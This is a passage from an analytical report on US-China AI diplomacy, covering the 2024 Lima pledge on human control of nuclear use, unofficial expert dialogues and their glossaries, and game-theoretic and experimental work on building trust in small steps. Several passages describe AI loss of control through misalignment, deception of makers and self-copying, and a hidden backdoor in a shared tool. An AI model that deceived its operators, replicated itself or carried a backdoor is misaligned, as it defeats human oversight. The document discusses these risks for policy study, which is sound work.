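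The United States could have voted against the resolution while still supporting human control, because the resolution also describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, which a government that relies on nuclear deterrence may not want to endorse. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote to a general dislike of international rules on AI, which American diplomats feared would lead to "a global governance regime". The United States was also one of five states to vote against a broader resolution on military AI, which 167 states supported, according to the United Nations. China neither opposed that resolution nor abstained.

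The nuclear vote suggests that neither government wanted to extend the Lima sentence through the United Nations. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. RSIS is more hopeful and values the resolution as a place for continuing talks.

The two governments could extend the sentence by themselves. They could adopt the British and French wording, or each could publish an account of how its own doctrine keeps humans in control, as the Assembly urged. It would be more useful for their officers to tell each other how many independent sources must confirm a warning before it reaches a leader. In the example above, a second source raised a 1 per cent chance to an even one. This exchange would also be the hardest step to agree on, because the information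 would help an enemy blind or deceive the sensors.

The 2026 agreements included no such extension. China's list of results from Xi's September visit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the AI dialogue and the incident channel but no pledge on human control. In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, though Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that they set no date. Sullivan had hoped for a dialogue of this kind, but AI does not seem to have been part of the plan. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's topics as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. So far, the leaders' statement on human control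 looks more like two parallel declarations than a foundation for further agreements.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

If both governments confirmed Bessent's account of the same summit, the agreement on human control would extend beyond nuclear weapons. In a CNBC interview reported by AsiaOne, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said the rule was that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

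These are three different rules. The first would apply to a drone choosing which truck to hit. A general's approval of the campaign would satisfy the last, regardless of what the drones did afterwards. All three cover much more than nuclear weapons, but requiring a human to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human "control".

None of the written statements released after the talks contains the agreement. In Xinhua's English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The fuller Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by Yang and Wang (2026), does not mention them either. It does report that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence",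 so Chinese state media were willing to print the American term when reporting his words. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

An omission from a Chinese readout proves little by itself, since the first one from Lima was also incomplete. But the ministry supplied the missing material within hours then, and it seems to have done nothing similar after Shenzhen. Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a specific agreement about war, or the leaders may have agreed and Beijing preferred not to write it down. Either way, neither government can hold the other to a text, and the Shenzhen understanding is weaker evidence of Chinese intentions than the Lima sentence.

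### Why a promise to abstain builds no record of use

Statements of this kind provide some evidence of which principles a government will endorse publicly alongside a rival and, over time, whether it will repeat them under new leaders or accept a more demanding version. The evidence is modest when the government gives up little by making the promise and nobody can check whether it is kept.

A promise to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons provides no evidence about an AI tool or its maker. If both governments kept that promise for the next twenty years, they would still have no forecasts to score and no errors to compare, because they would not have used the tool. The hydrologists in the flood project would know far more about their system after a single wet season.

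The Lima statement still allows a shared AI tool, such as one that searches satellite images for signs of a treaty violation. The UN General Assembly noted that AI might improve the verification of nuclear disarmament. Neither government has agreed to keep AI out of verification, but both would need experience with such a system before either had reason to rely on it.

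## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

The Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. American and Chinese experts in the dialogue agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they did so at least six months before Biden and Xi affirmed this principle in Lima. Other groups hold similar meetings, but this dialogue has an unusually full public record, including two glossaries in which each team explains what it means by terms such as "loss of control".

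### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at a peace conference that Tsinghua held in July 2019. Xiao, deputy director of CISS, described its origins in Brookings' public webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). After the session, people from Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two institutions could discuss AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, feared that each country would build up military AI because the other was doing so, and that they had little contact through which to explain their intentions. Norms on nuclear weapons had begun between the United States and the Soviet Union and then spread to other countries, and Meserole hoped that norms on AI would spread in the same way.

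The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which the teams held in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. During the pandemic, the teams met online. The ninth round was in Munich in February 2024, and the twelfth was there a year later. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, has led the American team. Xiao described a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, not all of whom attend every round.

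The teams published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole thought made people more willing to speak. Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos, and Meserole found the ones on how AI systems fail the most useful. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand these failures and will rush unsafe systems into service, they have a reason to rush their own. A competent Chinese memo weakens that reason, though it does not show that the Chinese armed forces will act on what its writers know.

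The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, who designed many of them, began with simple hypothetical cases, such as the accidental use of a conventional weapon that relies on AI. Schneider wrote these cases so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. Later, at in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared most.

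### How the two glossaries came about

Early on, the participants found that they could not be sure what the other side meant by basic terms. Xiao was encouraged that the five official nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of discussion. The AI teams settled for a less ambitious exercise in which each compiled its own definitions, from its government's documents where possible, and then compared them with the other's.

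The two teams started with six terms in Munich in February 2024, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Both teams published a first glossary that year. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they proposed 20 more terms, about the risks of AI, at the twelfth round in February 2025, and that each side defined nine of them. The American team added another term in January 2026. It was probably "loss of control", since the Chinese team had published an entry on it three weeks earlier.

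Separate definitions are arguably more useful than a joint one would have been, because negotiators can hide a disagreement behind a vague phrase. But none of the definitions is official, and an entry by a single scholar is weaker evidence of a government's thinking than one that quotes a government paper.

### What the definitions reveal

The American glossary (Brookings, 2024), which the team has since extended, defines loss of control as a situation where "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and a system's ability to deceive people or copy itself.

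Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li acknowledges that Chinese writers have no settled definition and proposes that control is lost if the system does not work towards the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Li also includes a case from a Chinese policy framework, that of extremists using AI to learn how to make missiles or nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

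Both definitions would cover a model that copies itself to an outside server and resists its operators. But if a chatbot explained to a terrorist how to make a nerve agent, while its engineers could switch it off at any moment, this would be loss of control over dangerous knowledge under the Chinese entry and misuse under the American definition. A forecasting system that underestimates a flood's height by two metres has missed its intended objective, so it arguably meets the first part of Li's definition, but it clearly does not meet the American one. If the new incident channel promised a warning after any "loss of control", the two governments would expect warnings about different incidents.

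The breadth of the Chinese entry may also affect what officials are willing to discuss. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* predicts that Chinese authorities are unlikely to give much support to proposals about AI escaping human control, and that proposals aimed at criminals and terrorists may do better. Li's entry is broad enough that a Chinese official could accept a meeting on "loss of control" and discuss only terrorists.

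The American and Chinese entries for "meaningful human control" differ in another way. The American entry's criteria are whether operators make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to judge that a strike is lawful, and have a tested weapon and proper training. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that the phrase is not an official military term and takes it to mean that a person confirms critical steps, such as verifying a target. An officer who approves a recommendation on a screen within thirty seconds could meet the Chinese description, but whether the officer meets the American one depends on what the officer knew.

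The American definition of autonomous weapons covers any weapon that can select and attack targets on its own once activated, even if a supervisor can override it. The Chinese team quotes its government's narrower class of "unacceptable" weapons, which are lethal, need no human at any point in the mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that people cannot predict. If a weapon must have all five features, which is the natural reading, adding an off switch takes it out of the class. A joint promise to renounce "unacceptable" weapons would therefore require the two countries to give up very little.

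The entries on reliability are the most relevant to a shared AI tool. The American one, taken from Pentagon principles, ties reliability to "explicit, well-defined uses" and to testing within them. By that standard, a system's good flood forecasts would not show that it is reliable for checking a treaty. The Chinese entry requires good results under various conditions and some resistance to malicious attack, which is closer to what a system would need to check a treaty.

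### Scientists, business groups and AI companies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Siddiqui (2025) counts among the unofficial efforts that complement official ones, draw more on scientists than on security specialists. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The group first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, it proposed five red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these things. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that some people from Chinese companies signed. In Venice in September 2024, the group asked states to prepare for AI emergencies together and to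 fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called on developers to give assurances of safety before releasing powerful systems.

The National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Participants in the eighth round, held in Beijing in late October 2025, agreed on a text, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). They noted that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean both safety and security and does not match American usage. They thought that evaluation methods whose results each side could use were a more realistic early goal than uniform standards. They also asked for a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control over AI, protected from disputes between the two governments.

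The text comes close to proposing joint use, since it recommends joint research on AI models for healthcare, biotechnology and green technology, which it treats as less sensitive for national security. Biotechnology is an odd choice because Xiao and colleagues name the misuse of biology as one of the two AI dangers that most deserve attention. A joint biological model might therefore not be low-stakes.

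OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere also met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relays a Financial Times report. The headline is misleading about the Chinese side, since DailyAI's summary of the same report lists delegates from Tsinghua and state-backed bodies and notes that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent. In another series of dialogues, experts with close government ties met in Thailand in May 2024, within days of the first official talks, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported. In Track 1.5 meetings, officials join in a private capacity. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one in Beijing in August 2026 that had AI on its agenda.

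The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in a piece that Jewish World Review republished in September 2026, counted a dozen such discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. She was probably counting series rather than individual meetings, of which there have been at least 14: six rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua from February 2024 to June 2026, the four meetings of scientists, two recent rounds on the digital economy and the two in Geneva.

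### Did the experts influence the Lima statement?

Ideas from these meetings could reach a government in writing or through the people who attend. R. David Edelman of MIT, a participant who has worked in the US government, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies. He said they rely on outsiders to explore what might be possible, then take up the results or ignore them. Some Chinese participants could also carry ideas to the government themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Andrew Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, all have roles in the country's new AI safety body, whose exact relationship to the government is unclear.

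Human control over nuclear use is the best test of whether either route works, because the experts clearly agreed on it before the presidents did. Brookings described the experts' agreement before the official talks of May 2024. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl said the team was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed a principle that participants in the dialogue had agreed on. Andrew Forrest, founder of the Minderoo Foundation, went further and attributed the presidents' progress to the publication of "a common glossary".

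Forrest's account does not fit the record well. The experts had agreed on the principle months before either glossary appeared. The Lima sentence also leaves "human control" undefined, although both teams had already explained how they understood a very similar phrase.

Kahl's more modest suggestion could be right, but the dates do not prove it. Washington had another reason to propose the sentence, since the Biden administration had just adopted such a rule for itself. China's agreement is harder to explain. If the dialogue made a difference, it was most likely to China's decision, perhaps because Chinese experts could tell their government that the Americans meant the principle seriously and that China would give up little by accepting it. This is a guess, which an internal draft or an official's recollection of having used the experts' work could support. Edelman considers it a merit of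 unofficial talks that governments keep "total deniability", but that also makes such evidence unlikely to appear.

The official talks in Geneva are a reason to doubt that the influence was large. The Brookings team had hoped that its quiet work would help officials deal with each other directly. But after nine rounds of unofficial talks, the two governments' delegations arrived in Geneva with different ideas of the agenda. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and takes part in the dialogue, later called the meeting "shambolic" for this reason.

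A similar coincidence occurred in 2026. On 3 September, Xiao (2026) suggested in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the governments begin by naming emergency contacts for AI, and later that month they announced the incident channel. But the idea was already common enough to have drawn criticism from, for instance, a China-US Focus commentator who called an AI hotline questionable. Anyone who had proposed such a hotline could claim credit for the channel on the same grounds.

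### What holds the dialogues back

Participants are fairly open about some of their difficulties. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments hold the power to decide. Many of the dialogues consist largely of former officials and policy scholars, who have neither that knowledge nor that power. The digital economy group wanted AI companies to join its talks and more technical experts to join government delegations.

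Engineers may have good reasons to avoid these dialogues. Xiao reports that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become rarer, and wants them to be able to meet without fearing that it will make later travel harder or damage their employers' reputations. The digital economy text asks Washington to ease visas for Chinese scholars who attend AI conferences. Governments and companies worry about what participants might reveal. Guest and Williams warn that a participant might deliberately disclose what a country's systems can do, believing this would build trust. Even safety advice can help a rival, because some methods that make a model easier to control also make it more useful.

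The people who do attend are not typical. Xiao says the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has survived partly because both teams are convinced that the subject is extremely important. Someone who thought talking to the other side was pointless would probably not spend years doing it. The teams are also too small to represent the range of opinion at home. At the Brookings webinar, one Chinese member, Lu Chuanying, doubted that current methods would lead to AI as capable as people across most tasks, and Xiao pointed out that some Chinese scientists strongly believed they would. If the participants agree on something, that suggests agreement is possible, but it is only weak evidence that either government, or either country's experts in general, would accept it.

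Most of what the public knows about these meetings also comes from the people who run them. At the webinar, where the dialogue's main funder also spoke, Xiao judged that the dialogue had achieved its original aims. Singer (2026), who urged the governments to begin talks on AI in May 2026, also convenes unofficial talks. Their accounts may still be accurate, and they include some admissions of difficulty. Xiao conceded that tension between the two countries had limited progress, and Schneider conceded that the American side had published policies on military AI that the Chinese side had yet to match. But outsiders cannot check how often a round failed or which proposals one team rejected.

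### What the meetings have produced

The most obvious result of these dialogues is that the participants get to know each other. Meserole described the dialogue as a place of high trust, while Edelman insists that it rests on "mutual interest" and that the two governments do not trust each other. Both can be right, since Meserole was talking about a few dozen people who had eaten dinner together for years. Their trust may help in a crisis if someone in government knows whom to call, but it does not automatically extend to the institutions they come from.

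The glossaries are a more durable product, because newcomers can use them without having met anyone involved. The dialogues have also produced draft proposals. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, members of both teams respond to a plan for deciding which military AI dangers to tackle first. Kahl proposes a shared list of how military AI systems fail, and an exchange of documents, though not code, on how each side tests them. Sun Chenghao of CISS suggests a log of cases in which a system's decisions depart from what its operators expected. A shared tool would need a similar record, but Sun has in mind systems that armed forces already use.

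No published account describes the two teams using the same AI system on a shared task. The mixed teams in the war games came closest, but there the AI was part of the scenario they were discussing. So the dialogues have produced no evidence about any AI tool or its maker, and their evidence about the other side is more about individuals than governments.

The glossary teams could change that quite easily, because they already have bilingual experts and pairs of texts whose meaning matters to both sides. The English version of Li's entry contains the phrase "without insufficient management", which reverses the Chinese meaning that the danger arises when management is insufficient. Each team could translate the glossaries with its own copy of the same open-weight model and mark the errors separately. The teams could then compare their marks at the next round.

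## Theories of building trust in small steps

A translation exercise of that kind would put almost nothing at risk, and its supporters would hope it led to larger projects. Theorists have studied whether small steps can build trust in this way since about 1960, mostly with nuclear rivals and business partners in mind. The main accounts come from the economists Thomas Schelling and Joel Watson, the psychologist Charles Osgood and the political scientist Andrew Kydd. All four expect small steps to help, but Watson's and Kydd's models also imply limits on how quickly the stakes can grow and how small the first step can be. Those limits matter for a plan to start with joint work on floods and eventually extend it to missiles.

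### Schelling's instalments

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers two parties who would both gain from an agreement that no court will enforce. Each has a reason to cheat once the other has done its part. Many such agreements survive because cheating would lose a party later agreements worth more than the immediate gain. But each party has to believe that the other sees this too, and neither may be willing to count on that when the issue is large. Schelling therefore suggests that they negotiate minor items first, as practice. If these go well, the parties acquire "a tradition of trust".

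In Schelling's example, two parties each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second could save a million dollars by not paying, and the other party can see this, so neither pays. If they instead pay in a hundred instalments of $10,000, each can stop as soon as the other misses a payment, so neither risks more than $10,000.

The last instalment is a weak point because no later payment depends on it. With equal instalments, the loss would be only $10,000. But in a programme that begins with river forecasts and ends with a treaty checker, the last instalment is by far the largest.

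Schelling also points out that parties often cannot observe whether the other side has kept a promise, so they may have to base the bargain on something they can observe. Someone who buys votes in a secret ballot, for instance, may have to make payment depend on whether the candidate wins. Hydrologists who want all of a river's data might settle for hourly readings from forty named gauges because they can count those readings, but a government could deliver all of them and still hide how it was operating a dam.

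Schelling also thinks rivals benefit from keeping some minor issues open. If only the "ultimate issue" remains, they have nothing to practise on. If the minor issues become tied to the large one, an offer to discuss them looks like eagerness to settle everything. By this reasoning, American and Chinese negotiators were right to keep chip controls out of their September talks on AI.

### Osgood's unilateral first move

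In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, as a method for governments too hostile to strike even small bargains. He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke new threats, and he thought one side could start to reverse it alone. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*, which suggests GRIT for the war in Ukraine, explains that one party starts by announcing small conciliatory moves and making them without waiting for a deal.

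Osgood's rules limit the danger to the state that goes first. That state keeps its nuclear deterrent, so no single move can ruin it. It carries out each move on the announced date, whatever the rival has said, and invites the rival to respond in its own way. It continues for a while even without a response, but takes larger risks only if the rival reciprocates. Beijing, for example, could announce that it would publish hourly readings from forty gauges on the Yangtze from 1 March, and then start on that day. Without the announcement, American officials might attribute the release to chance or weakness.

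The method assumes that much of the rival's hostility comes from fear, which friendly conduct can reduce. A rival that wants to expand will take the concessions and give nothing back, though the first state should find this out after a few small moves. The rules do not specify how much a friendly move should change either state's view of the other.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that one government thinks it equally likely that the other is sincere or insincere about a joint project. A sincere partner never cheats. An insincere one cheats in 20 per cent of small rounds, and the cheating always comes to light. After one clean round, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the chance that the partner is sincere at

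0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56 per cent.

Suppose a partner is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, a sincere partner never cheats, and an insincere one has a 20 per cent chance of cheating in each round. An insincere partner would then get through five rounds without cheating about 33 per cent of the time, so five rounds without cheating raise the chance that the partner is sincere from 50 per cent to about 75 per cent. It takes fourteen such rounds to raise it above 95 per cent.

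These results depend heavily on the 20 per cent figure and on the assumption that all cheating is detected. If half of it goes unnoticed, five clean rounds raise the chance that the partner is sincere to only 63 per cent. If an insincere partner never cheats when the stakes are low, the chance stays at 50 per cent however many rounds there are, because sincere and insincere partners would have the same record.

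An insincere partner could have a good reason to wait before cheating. Suppose that cheating now gains 1 and cheating later, on a more serious matter, gains 10, which the partner discounts to 9 because of the delay. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the partner thinks the chance of reaching the more serious stage is greater than one in nine.

So the 20 per cent depends on what insincere governments expect to happen next. The more openly officials describe flood forecasting as a route to treaty verification, the less they can infer about the other government's good faith from its clean record on floods.

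### Watson's limit on how fast the stakes can rise

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other. They set the stakes of their relationship together, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. In the simpler model of *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), one party sets the stakes in each round and its partner then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the stakes. Betrayal brings the partner a larger gain, inflicts a loss on the first party and ends the relationship. Only the partner knows how much it would gain from betrayal.

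Suppose that the partner values a benefit one round later at 90 per cent of the same benefit now. Permanent cooperation at constant stakes is then worth ten rounds of benefits. A partner that would gain less than this from betrayal has no reason to betray. One that would gain twenty rounds' worth will do so eventually, and the first party would like it to happen while the stakes are low. The partner will betray now, and not in the next round, only if

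20 × present stakes ≥ present stakes + 0.9 × 20 × next stakes.

The stakes can therefore rise by at most 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent, from one round to the next. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 43 rounds. The stakes can rise faster if the partner has more to gain from betrayal, but never by more than about 11 per cent a round.

Holding rounds more often does little to speed up the growth in stakes, because a partner discounts a week's delay far less than a year's. If it discounts by 10 per cent a year, the stakes take at least 22 years to grow tenfold. Governments may be less patient. If there is also a 30 per cent chance each year that the project collapses for unrelated reasons, the stakes can grow by up to about 59 per cent a year, or tenfold in five years. But this instability also gives more partners a reason to betray, because they can no longer count on the benefits of cooperation.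 Betrayal becomes worthwhile for a gain equal to fewer than three years of those benefits, rather than ten.

Watson concludes that good partners can always build lasting cooperation, however unlikely each first seemed to be good, provided they can start small enough. Hua and Watson calculate the starting level for a case in which the first party would lose as much from a betrayal at full stakes as it gains from a year of full cooperation. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that party should start at about 47 per cent of full stakes if the partner is as likely to be good as bad, and at about 8 per cent if the partner has only a one-in-ten chance of being good. If the loss equalled the gains from twenty years of full cooperation instead of one, the starting level under their equations would be 12.5 per cent even with equal odds.

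It is also hard to keep to a slow plan. If every bad partner betrayed in the first round, a clean first round would prove that the partner was good, and the first party would want to jump straight to full stakes. But a bad partner that foresaw the jump would behave well in the first round. Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the first party would never want to change midway, and in these plans the stakes rise gradually. The official in the flood example who proposes a treaty checker after two good years is suggesting this kind of jump. Even a bad partner would have had good reason to send honest river data if it had expected the proposal.

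### Kydd's test for the first step

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asks when a trustworthy state can prove itself through a costly signal. His central result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) assigns numerical payoffs to Kydd's model. Two states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or cheat on one issue, then do the same on a second. Any state gets 0 if both cheat and −1 if it cooperates while the other cheats. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating a partner that cooperates, while a hostile state gets 1 and 2 respectively. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by the size of the first issue relative to the second, which is set at 1.

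Suppose each state sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is benign rather than hostile. If hostile states would cheat on a first step and benign states would not, that step reveals which type each state is. Two states that both cooperated can then safely cooperate again.

- Whatever its partner does, a hostile state gains the size of the step by cheating on it. But it gives up a 10 per cent chance of gaining 2 by exploiting a benign partner in the second round, which is worth 0.2. It will therefore reveal itself only if the step is at least 0.2.
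- By cooperating, a benign state gains the size of the step if its partner is benign and loses the same amount if it is hostile. With only a 10 per cent chance of a benign partner, the average loss is 0.8 times the step. In return it gets a 10 per cent chance of mutual cooperation worth 2 in the second round, so it will accept a step of up to 0.25.

The first step must therefore be between a fifth and a quarter as important as the issue that follows. The same calculation for other levels of trust gives these limits:

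| Initial chance that the other state is benign | Smallest step that exposes a hostile state | Largest step that a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.0204 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Above 50 per cent, a benign state would cooperate on the second issue without any test, and hostile states would behave well in a small first round to take advantage of this.

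In a later book, which Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd concludes that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The table supports this, since some step always works. But when trust is very low, the range of workable steps is so narrow that it would be hard to use. When trust is at 1 per cent, the two governments would have to judge the importance of the first step to within about 2 per cent, and nobody can measure a treaty's importance that precisely. In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes found that low initial trust did more damage than Kydd's model predicts.

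### Steps that inform and steps that are safe

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) describe small stakes as a low-risk opportunity to show a willingness to cooperate and to assess it in others. But low stakes can also make a step uninformative, because it provides evidence of a rival's good faith only if an insincere rival would have been tempted to behave differently. Whatever tempts an insincere rival usually hurts its partner, so the stakes must be high enough to test the rival's sincerity but low enough to limit the harm if it defects.

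Some scholars doubt that great powers can build trust in small steps. A state's efforts to protect itself can threaten others, a problem known as the security dilemma. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is even more pessimistic and thinks that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete as a result.

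That seems too strong as a general rule, because it leaves no room for the intermediate steps in Kydd's model. But flood forecasting does not seem to be one of those steps, because neither government would gain much by falsifying rainfall data. In Kydd's model, when trust is at 10 per cent, the first step should be a fifth as important as the missile treaty itself. Any low-stakes task is likely to fall short of that, because by definition it must not affect either state's security.

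There may be a partial solution. Kydd's model uses a single number to set both what a hostile state gains by cheating and what its partner loses, but in practice these can differ. Suppose a government lets foreign engineers inspect the full logs of a shared system at one of its own ministries. The visitors risk little, while a host that has tampered with the system risks exposure. Admitting an embarrassing AI failure through the incident channel would work similarly. Such steps would not reliably distinguish honest governments from insincere ones, because honest governments have secrets too and might refuse, and an insincere one might edit the logs before the engineers arrived.

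### Other reasons to start small

Small steps could help show whether a partner is competent, even if they never caught a cheat. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) considers buyers who give a supplier in a poorer country a trial order before a large one, to learn whether the supplier can do the work. Trial orders can reveal this because an incompetent supplier, unlike a dishonest one, cannot choose to perform well until the stakes rise. Similarly, suppose that a competent ministry delivers complete data on time in 95 per cent of weeks and an incompetent one in 60 per cent. Five good weeks in a row would raise the probability that a ministry is competent from 50 to about 91 per cent.

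How useful small steps are depends on whether the more serious task needs the same skills, which no theory of trust can settle. Prompt rainfall data from a weather service is good evidence about that service, but treaty work would probably fall to different officials, who would be handling secret images and might have orders to disclose as little as possible. Similarly, only tests of shared AI tools can show whether their performance on a low-stakes task carries over to a more serious one.

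Another reply is that small projects create habits and domestic supporters, which would change a state's motives. In Watson's and Kydd's models, those motives are fixed and small steps only reveal them. In the example with a 10 per cent discount, a partner that would gain twelve rounds' worth of benefits from betrayal will eventually betray. If river agencies, companies and downstream towns would punish the government for ending the project, its gain might fall to nine rounds' worth, and it would have no reason to betray.

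The models can show how large that change must be, but not whether it will happen. A few dozen hydrologists probably have little influence over either country's armed forces. A joint project may also create opponents, such as security officials who worry about leaks. Supporters of a flood project would have little reason to object if their government cheated on a missile treaty, unless the cheating threatened the flood project.

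Watson's own answer to the dilemma is to raise the stakes slowly enough to expose bad faith while the losses are still bearable. This requires a high-stakes task that can be divided into parts, as some treaty verification can. The two governments could first use the tool on sites whose contents both already know, then on retired missiles, and only later on missiles in service. Warning of a nuclear attack is much harder to divide, because even the first serious mistake could be catastrophic. Officials would also have to judge how patient the other government is, because that determines how fast the stakes can rise.

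The approach also requires betrayal to be visible. In Hua and Watson's model, a betrayal ends the relationship at once. But a hidden backdoor in a shared tool would go unnoticed, so the governments would keep raising the stakes on schedule, and each increase would let the backdoor's maker take more.

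## Laboratory experiments on starting with small stakes

In most experiments, players learn of a betrayal as soon as the round ends, which is an easier case than a hidden backdoor. People in these games usually cooperate more readily when they risk little, but much of that cooperation can disappear once the stakes rise.

### The push–pull game

Andreoni and Samuelson used a two-player game with two rounds. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to take a set number of points for themselves or give three times as many to the other player. For example, the set number might be 3 in the first round and 7 in the second.

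| Choices | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both push | 9 points each | 21 points each |
| Both pull | 3 points each | 7 points each |
| One pulls, the other pushes | 12 for the puller, 0 for the pusher | 28 for the puller, 0 for the pusher |

Pushing is the cooperative choice, but a player always earns more in a given round by pulling. Suppose your partner pushes in the first round and will push again only if you did too. With the smaller stake first, you earn 12 + 7 = 19 points if you pull in both rounds, and 9 + 28 = 37 if you push and then pull. With the larger stake first, the totals are 31 and 33. Starting small gives even a selfish player a strong reason to cooperate at first, so cooperation in the first round is weak evidence that a player is unselfish.

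In 2002, 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin each played this game 20 times, never with the same partner twice. In each game, a computer randomly split 10 points between the two stakes. The table gives some of the results. The last column is calculated from the others and could range from 10 points, if nobody ever pushed, to 30.

| Stakes in rounds 1 and 2 | Pushed in round 1 | Pushed in round 2 | Average points per player |
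|---|---|---|---|
| 9, then 1 | 17% | 38% | 13.8 |
| 7, then 3 | 16% | 22% | 13.6 |
| 5, then 5 | 42% | 14% | 15.6 |
| 4, then 6 | 55% | 16% | 16.3 |
| 3, then 7 | 67% | 13% | 15.8 |
| 1, then 9 | 78% | 8% | 13.0 |

Players did best overall when the stakes started fairly small, mainly because they cooperated more in the first round. But cooperation rarely lasted. In games where both rounds had something at stake, there were 232 pairs in which both players cooperated in the first round, and only 26 of those pairs did so again in the second.

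The smallest first step produced the most cooperation in the first round and the least in the second. When all 10 points were in a single round, between 10 and 13 per cent of players pushed, so playing a first round worth 1 point did nothing to increase cooperation in the round worth 9. This fits Kydd's model, in which a first step can be too small to be informative. The result is discouraging for a plan that would start with floods and move on to missiles.

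Some risk may even increase cooperation. In three experiments with Canadian undergraduates, strangers cooperated more in a repeated game with real money and visible choices than in one with no money and secret choices, though the visible choices may explain the difference rather than the money. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban and Rigdon, 2008) compared small, rising investments in a partner with a single investment and with other patterns, and the results were mixed.

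### When players choose the stakes

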